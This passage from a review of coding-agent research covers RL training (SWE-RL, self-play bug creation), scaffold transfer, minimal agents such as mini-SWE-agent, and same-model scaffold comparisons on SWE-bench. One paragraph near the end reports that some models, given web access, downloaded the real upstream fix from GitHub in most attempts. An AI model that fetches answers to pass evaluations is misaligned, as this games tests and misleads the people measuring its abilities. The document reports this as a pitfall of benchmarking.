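A simpler test, which gave each model the right files and a single attempt, isolates the effect of training. The original Llama resolved 5.4% of tasks, compared with 29.6% for a version fine-tuned on worked solutions and 34.8% for the SWE-RL model. Much of the improvement over the original came from learning the required format, which Llama had followed 12.2% of the time. The 5-point lead over the fine-tuned version is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added, but with 500 tasks it is less than two standard errors.

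In SWE-RL, the model gave one answer and never saw what its patch did, so the training was not agentic reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues listed this as a limitation, writing that the pipeline's "external structure" kept the model from learning through interaction, and they planned to train an agent next. Agentless's fixed order of steps was meant to protect against the model's mistakes, but that order also made it harder to train the model to avoid them.

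### Self-Play SWE-RL

Wei and Zhang both worked on the sequel, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. The paper trained a single model to create bugs and repair them, using a shell and an editor in both roles. The model receives a project with its software installed, but no issues, no list of tests, and no instructions for running them.

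In the first role, the model works out how to run the project's tests, breaks some of the code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. In the second role, the same model receives the broken project and the reverse of the test changes, which specifies what the repaired code must do. Some of its failed repairs become new, more complex bugs for it to fix.

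A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for creating a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* in all other cases

The reward is about 0.78 for a bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it repairs half the time. This should push the model towards bugs it can only just repair. But rewarding any bug that passed the checks worked almost as well, perhaps because a few attempts give only a noisy estimate of difficulty.

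Self-play improved a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning that used human-written issues and tests from the same projects. Training only on a stored collection of bugs generated during self-play did worse, which suggests that it helps to generate new bugs as the model changes.

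The paper presents its work as a first step toward "superintelligent systems that exceed human capabilities" in understanding and creating software. The results support the narrower claim that a model can improve at fixing bugs without human-written tasks. The model still learned from projects that people had written, and neither benchmark tests whether it can surpass people.

### From one scaffold to another

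If training teaches general skills such as finding and repairing faults, a model trained in one scaffold should also do well in others. The gains should shrink in other scaffolds if the model mostly learns habits specific to the original one.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued for training general skills. At the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in an Agentless-style pipeline, first on about 150 billion tokens of GitHub and synthetic data and then on written reasoning. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the editing step, with rewards based on test results. The model resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it generated 40 patches and 40 tests per task. After they fine-tuned it on SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories, it resolved 48.6% as an agent in a single attempt.

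To find out how much the pipeline training had helped, they fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the same trajectories. The pipeline-trained model needed only about 100 of them to match the original's performance with all 5,016. However, more than half of the 150 billion tokens in the first stage of training came from a synthetic set that included examples of agents at work. A version trained only through that stage caught up with the fully trained one after about 200 trajectories. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the large early dataset rather than from practice in the pipeline.

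Nvidia ran a cleaner test and found a smaller effect. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning on code repair alone to a 30-billion-parameter model, with another model judging the patches. Its score on Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands. In a separate comparison, adding pipeline examples to the agent trajectories used for fine-tuning raised the OpenHands score from 48.9% to 49.9%. Each OpenHands gain is about 5 tasks out of 500, so either could be due to chance.

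Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, found much larger losses when they moved models between scaffolds. They built a program that connects any model to an unmodified scaffold, and used it to test four fine-tuned models and their two base models. Of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands trajectories, and the other two by different methods.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
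|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

*Percentage of SWE-bench Verified resolved. The first four models share one base and the last two another.*

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a shell, than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because the model wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode could not read. Thangarajah and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the base models' scores varied less. The variation was smaller in percentage points, but the base Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, compared with 29% for SWE-Lego.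 The OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models also come from other teams' reports, so differences in test settings may explain part of the drop.

Thangarajah and colleagues blame mismatched planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. To test this, they fine-tuned another Qwen model on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code, each with a planning phase. The model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, without a separate planning step at test time. Training on the planning phases alone gave a similar gain in Claude Code. But those phases also contain Claude Code's commands and formats, so the effect of learning to plan cannot be separated from that of learning the scaffold.

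These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kimi-Dev and Nemotron-Cascade 2 had both been trained on agent trajectories before their agent tests, whereas the models in the DCAS table were tested in some scaffolds that were not in their training. When Yang and colleagues at Moonshot put Kimi-Dev into SWE-agent without training it on agent trajectories, it did worse than a version that had skipped reinforcement learning, and they suspected that it had overfitted to the pipeline's format. The DCAS table also shows plenty of transfer, with the fine-tuned models beating their base models in 15 of 16 comparisons. The only exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where its commands were unreadable.

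## 2025 to 2026: Minimal agents and tests of what a scaffold still adds

In July 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly everything the team's 2024 paper had recommended. The model gets only a shell, with no file viewer, search commands, edit command or syntax check. The agent's core is about 100 lines of Python.

mini-SWE-agent is a plain ReAct loop in which every action is a shell command. On the Django username bug, the model could find the two patterns with `grep`, change them with `sed`, and run a short script to try a name with a trailing line break. Each command runs in its own process, so moving to another folder in one step has no effect on the next. This makes the agent easy to run in a sandbox. The history only grows. SWE-agent cut old observations down to a single line, but the new agent keeps everything, so a saved trajectory is exactly the text that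 the model read. The mini-SWE-agent documentation recommends this for debugging and fine-tuning.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the minimal agent resolved 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Kilian Lieret, one of its developers, wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in an unpublished scaffold. After more than a year of work on SWE-agent, the team had not expected such a small program to come so close.

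Lieret's explanation was that earlier scaffolds had mostly worked around models' bad behaviour. The models of 2024 would rerun a failed command unchanged, assume that a command with no output had never run, and get the whitespace wrong in their edits. By 2025, companies were training models specifically to act as agents, and most of the workarounds had become unnecessary. Lieret did not support this with an experiment that separated training from other improvements in the models. The concession is still notable because Lieret's group had become known for an elaborate interface.

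The team started a leaderboard called Bash Only, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that the ranking compares only the models. SWE-bench now shows this leaderboard by default for Verified. The team also recommended the minimal agent to anyone who wants to train a model without overfitting it to a particular scaffold. The losses that Thangarajah and colleagues measured when they moved trained models between scaffolds partly support this advice, though a model trained only in a bare shell might also overfit to the shell.

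Shunyu Yao, the first author of ReAct and a co-author of SWE-agent, gave a more general account of the change in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divided reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what a model knows before reinforcement learning starts. He argued that the priors had turned out to matter most, although researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm. Training on huge amounts of text gave a model general knowledge, and reasoning in words before acting let it apply that knowledge to many kinds of tasks. On this view, the written thought in the ReAct loop was a useful way to prompt and also helped make reinforcement learning work across tasks.

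The Illinois group also moved towards giving the model more freedom. Its Live-SWE-agent, from late 2025, starts with a bare shell and lets the model write its own tools as it works on an issue. A year earlier, the group had built Agentless because it did not trust models to choose their own next step.

### Did the gap shrink?

In 2024, SWE-agent's interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 11% to 18%. In 2025, Anthropic's scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 65% to 70%. Whether scaffolds had come to matter less depends on the measure. The relative gain in score fell from 64% to 8%, but the share of failures removed rose from 8% to 14%. The effect did shrink when measured by odds, the number of tasks resolved for each one left unresolved, which treat successes and failures symmetrically.

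The two pairs also use different tasks and different baselines. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists two more models that have scores both in mini-SWE-agent and in their developer's own scaffold:

| Model | Simple agent | Fuller scaffold | Relative gain | Failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0 | 18.0 | 64% | 8% | 1.78 |
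| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 21% | 23% | 1.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 70 | 8% | 14% | 1.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 3% | 8% | 1.11 |

*Percentage of tasks resolved, on SWE-bench Lite in the first row and Verified in the others.*

The two Claude models make the best comparison because they share a benchmark, a minimal agent and a developer. From the earlier model to the later one, the score rose by about 12 points in the minimal agent and about 6 in Anthropic's scaffold, and the gap between the two narrowed on every measure, as we would expect if Lieret's explanation is right.

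However, a five-point gap is only 25 tasks, and small differences in set-up can produce it. The survey lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% in SWE-agent, while Yang and colleagues reported 58.2% for the same model and scaffold in the SWE-smith paper.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Several groups ran more careful comparisons in 2026, holding the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the largest differences. It tested seven scaffolds, most of them general-purpose assistants rather than coding tools, on 350 GitHub issues from 43 projects. Each scaffold attempted every issue three times with each of three models, for a total of 22,050 attempts.

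| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

*Percentage of the 350 issues resolved, averaged over three runs.*

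The best and worst scaffolds were 24.3 points apart with the Qwen model and 10.2 points apart with each of the other two. The choice of model generally made a larger difference, as the models differed by 18 to 33 points within any one scaffold. Much of the variation between scaffolds comes from GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, a version of GenericAgent that a model had automatically rewritten. Without those two, the gap shrinks to 10.3 points with Qwen and to 4.4 and 5.6 points with the others. Meta-Harness did improve on GenericAgent with every model, but the rewriting used feedback from the same 350 issues, so its gains may not carry over to other issues.

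Zheng and colleagues also showed that the most basic part of an interface, the ability to edit files, still matters a lot. GLM 5.1 running in OpenClaw resolved only 19.3% of the issues when it had to return its fix as the text of a patch, because 69.1% of its patches would not apply. It resolved 71.2% when it edited the files directly and the benchmark program extracted the changes. GPT-4 Turbo had the same trouble with patches in the first SWE-bench tests. Any modern coding scaffold lets the model edit files, so all the scaffolds that researchers compare already include this 52-point gain.

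*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional tasks beyond bug fixing, such as preparing financial workbooks and machining parts. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the public tasks across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed between 13.2% and 20.4% across three. With the scaffold fixed to OpenClaw, 14 models passed between 4.3% and 21.1%. Sun and colleagues concluded that the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of a well-engineered scaffold.

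That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models. The scores of the five best models in OpenClaw span only 7 points, about as much as the scores of the three scaffolds did with Claude Opus 4.7, so the scaffold may matter as much as the model for someone choosing among leading models. On a later version of the benchmark with 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, three tasks ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, a lead small enough that changing the scaffold could easily reorder them.

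Sun and colleagues also found that models did not always do best in their own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 20.4% in Cursor. GPT-5.5 did best in OpenAI's Codex, but GPT-5.4 passed just 7.2% there, compared with 20.5% in OpenClaw.

### Up to 40 times the tokens?

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found small differences in success between scaffolds but very large ones in cost. They tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and a version of OpenHands, running each combination once on 50 command-line tasks. The pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50% respectively with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap with MiniMax runs from 0 to 18 points, so 50 tasks are too few to tell a large effect from none. The paper's breakdown of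 failures also lists slightly fewer successes than these percentages imply, which would widen the largest gap to 10 points.

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, but this figure may be unreliable. Vats and Golev had to rely on the totals that each scaffold reported, and Goose may count tokens differently. Its total works out at about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is hardly enough for the instructions, let alone a history that the scaffold sends again at every turn. OpenCode and OpenHands reported their totals in a common format, and those two differed by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

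### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

A gap between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the gap between two runs of the same scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 Verified tasks that human annotators had rated hardest, and four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks. They repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

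On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, mini-SWE-agent, which is a bare shell, did about as well as Claude Code, a full commercial product. They differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with a 90% interval from 1.2 points in Claude Code's favour to 0.9 in mini-SWE-agent's.

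Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code, much as Yang and colleagues had done with SWE-agent in 2024, when removing the edit command lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score when either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its shell was removed. A loss of several points could go unnoticed in a set this small, but the result is consistent with Lieret's view that strong models no longer need special tools.

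Two pairings did show larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs. The two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set, so part of that lead may be luck.

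Cost varied more than success, though by far less than 40 times. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. One reason is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a short prompt does not guarantee a low total cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

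Access to the answers can distort all these comparisons. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access and cut off the network after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that the history of some test projects still contained later fixes, and removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. A scaffold with a better web search tool could therefore score higher without being better at programming.

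### Why the comparisons disagree

Liu and Han chose three established coding agents, while Zheng and colleagues included assistants that were not built mainly for programming. Both groups tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its scores varied by 10 points across Zheng and colleagues' seven assistants, but on Liu and Han's larger task set, the 90% intervals ruled out any difference above 3.2 points between the three coding agents.

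The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues saw this in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models in more than one scaffold on several kinds of tasks. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and other tools, replacing a general scaffold with one designed for research helped some models and hindered others. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code helped every model. When effects vary as they do on GAIA, the average over many models can be close to zero even if one model gains or loses a lot, and the results of a study of two or three models could vary widely depending on which models it includes.

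Gundlach and colleagues stress the importance of scaffolds, which explained more of the variation in their data than models did. However, their analysis accounts for the price of each run first. Better models usually cost more, so the analysis attributes some of the difference between models to price. Most of the specialised scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a scaffold is good in general or only suits that benchmark.

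Model size and training may explain part of the dependence. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the weakest model was by far the most sensitive to its scaffold. nanobot trailed the best scaffold by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-5.4's poor results in Codex show that strong models can be sensitive too.

### Longer tasks

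Fixing a single bug may no longer be the best test of what a scaffold adds. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests whether a team of agents can do better on larger projects, which can overwhelm a single agent. In 2024, Neubig had argued for single agents, partly because specialists lose information when they pass summaries to one another. The new design avoids some of that problem. A manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on each other, then assigns them to "engineer" agents that all have the same abilities. Each engineer works in its own copy of the code, tests its changes, and merges them into the shared version through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes.

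Geng and Neubig built both the team and the single agent on OpenHands and tested them on two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite involves writing 16 Python libraries from skeletons, and PaperBench involves writing the code behind published research papers.

| Model | PaperBench, single | PaperBench, team | Commit0-Lite, single | Commit0-Lite, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
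| GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 46.5 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 57.0 |

*Average score in per cent. Teams had two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite.*

The team scored higher in all six comparisons, and every gain except GLM 4.7's on Commit0-Lite was statistically significant in a one-sided test. When Claude's engineers shared one workspace on PaperBench instead of working in separate copies of the code, they scored 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent. More engineers did not always help, since eight did worse than four on Commit0-Lite.

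The team also used more resources. On Commit0-Lite with Claude, it took 313 steps on average, compared with 85 for the single agent, cost about four times as much, and needed more than twice as long. When Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, its score barely improved and sometimes fell. This is good evidence that a single agent stalls, especially on PaperBench, where Claude stopped after 67 steps on average with a limit of 100. But the extra money could instead pay for several single-agent attempts per library, which would be a stronger baseline. Agentless had gained much of its lead in 2024 by making many attempts and choosing among them.

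The SWE-bench team also moved to larger projects. *ProgramBench*, released in May 2026, gives a model a working program and its documentation but none of its source code. The model must design and write a new codebase that behaves the same way, and hidden tests compare the two programs. Every model attempts the benchmark's 200 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSWE, another new benchmark of long programming tasks (not the 2025 model DeepSWE-Preview), also compares models in a fixed scaffold. Using the same scaffold makes the models easier to rank, but the results do not show whether a team of agents would do better on the kind of work where Geng and Neubig found teams most useful.
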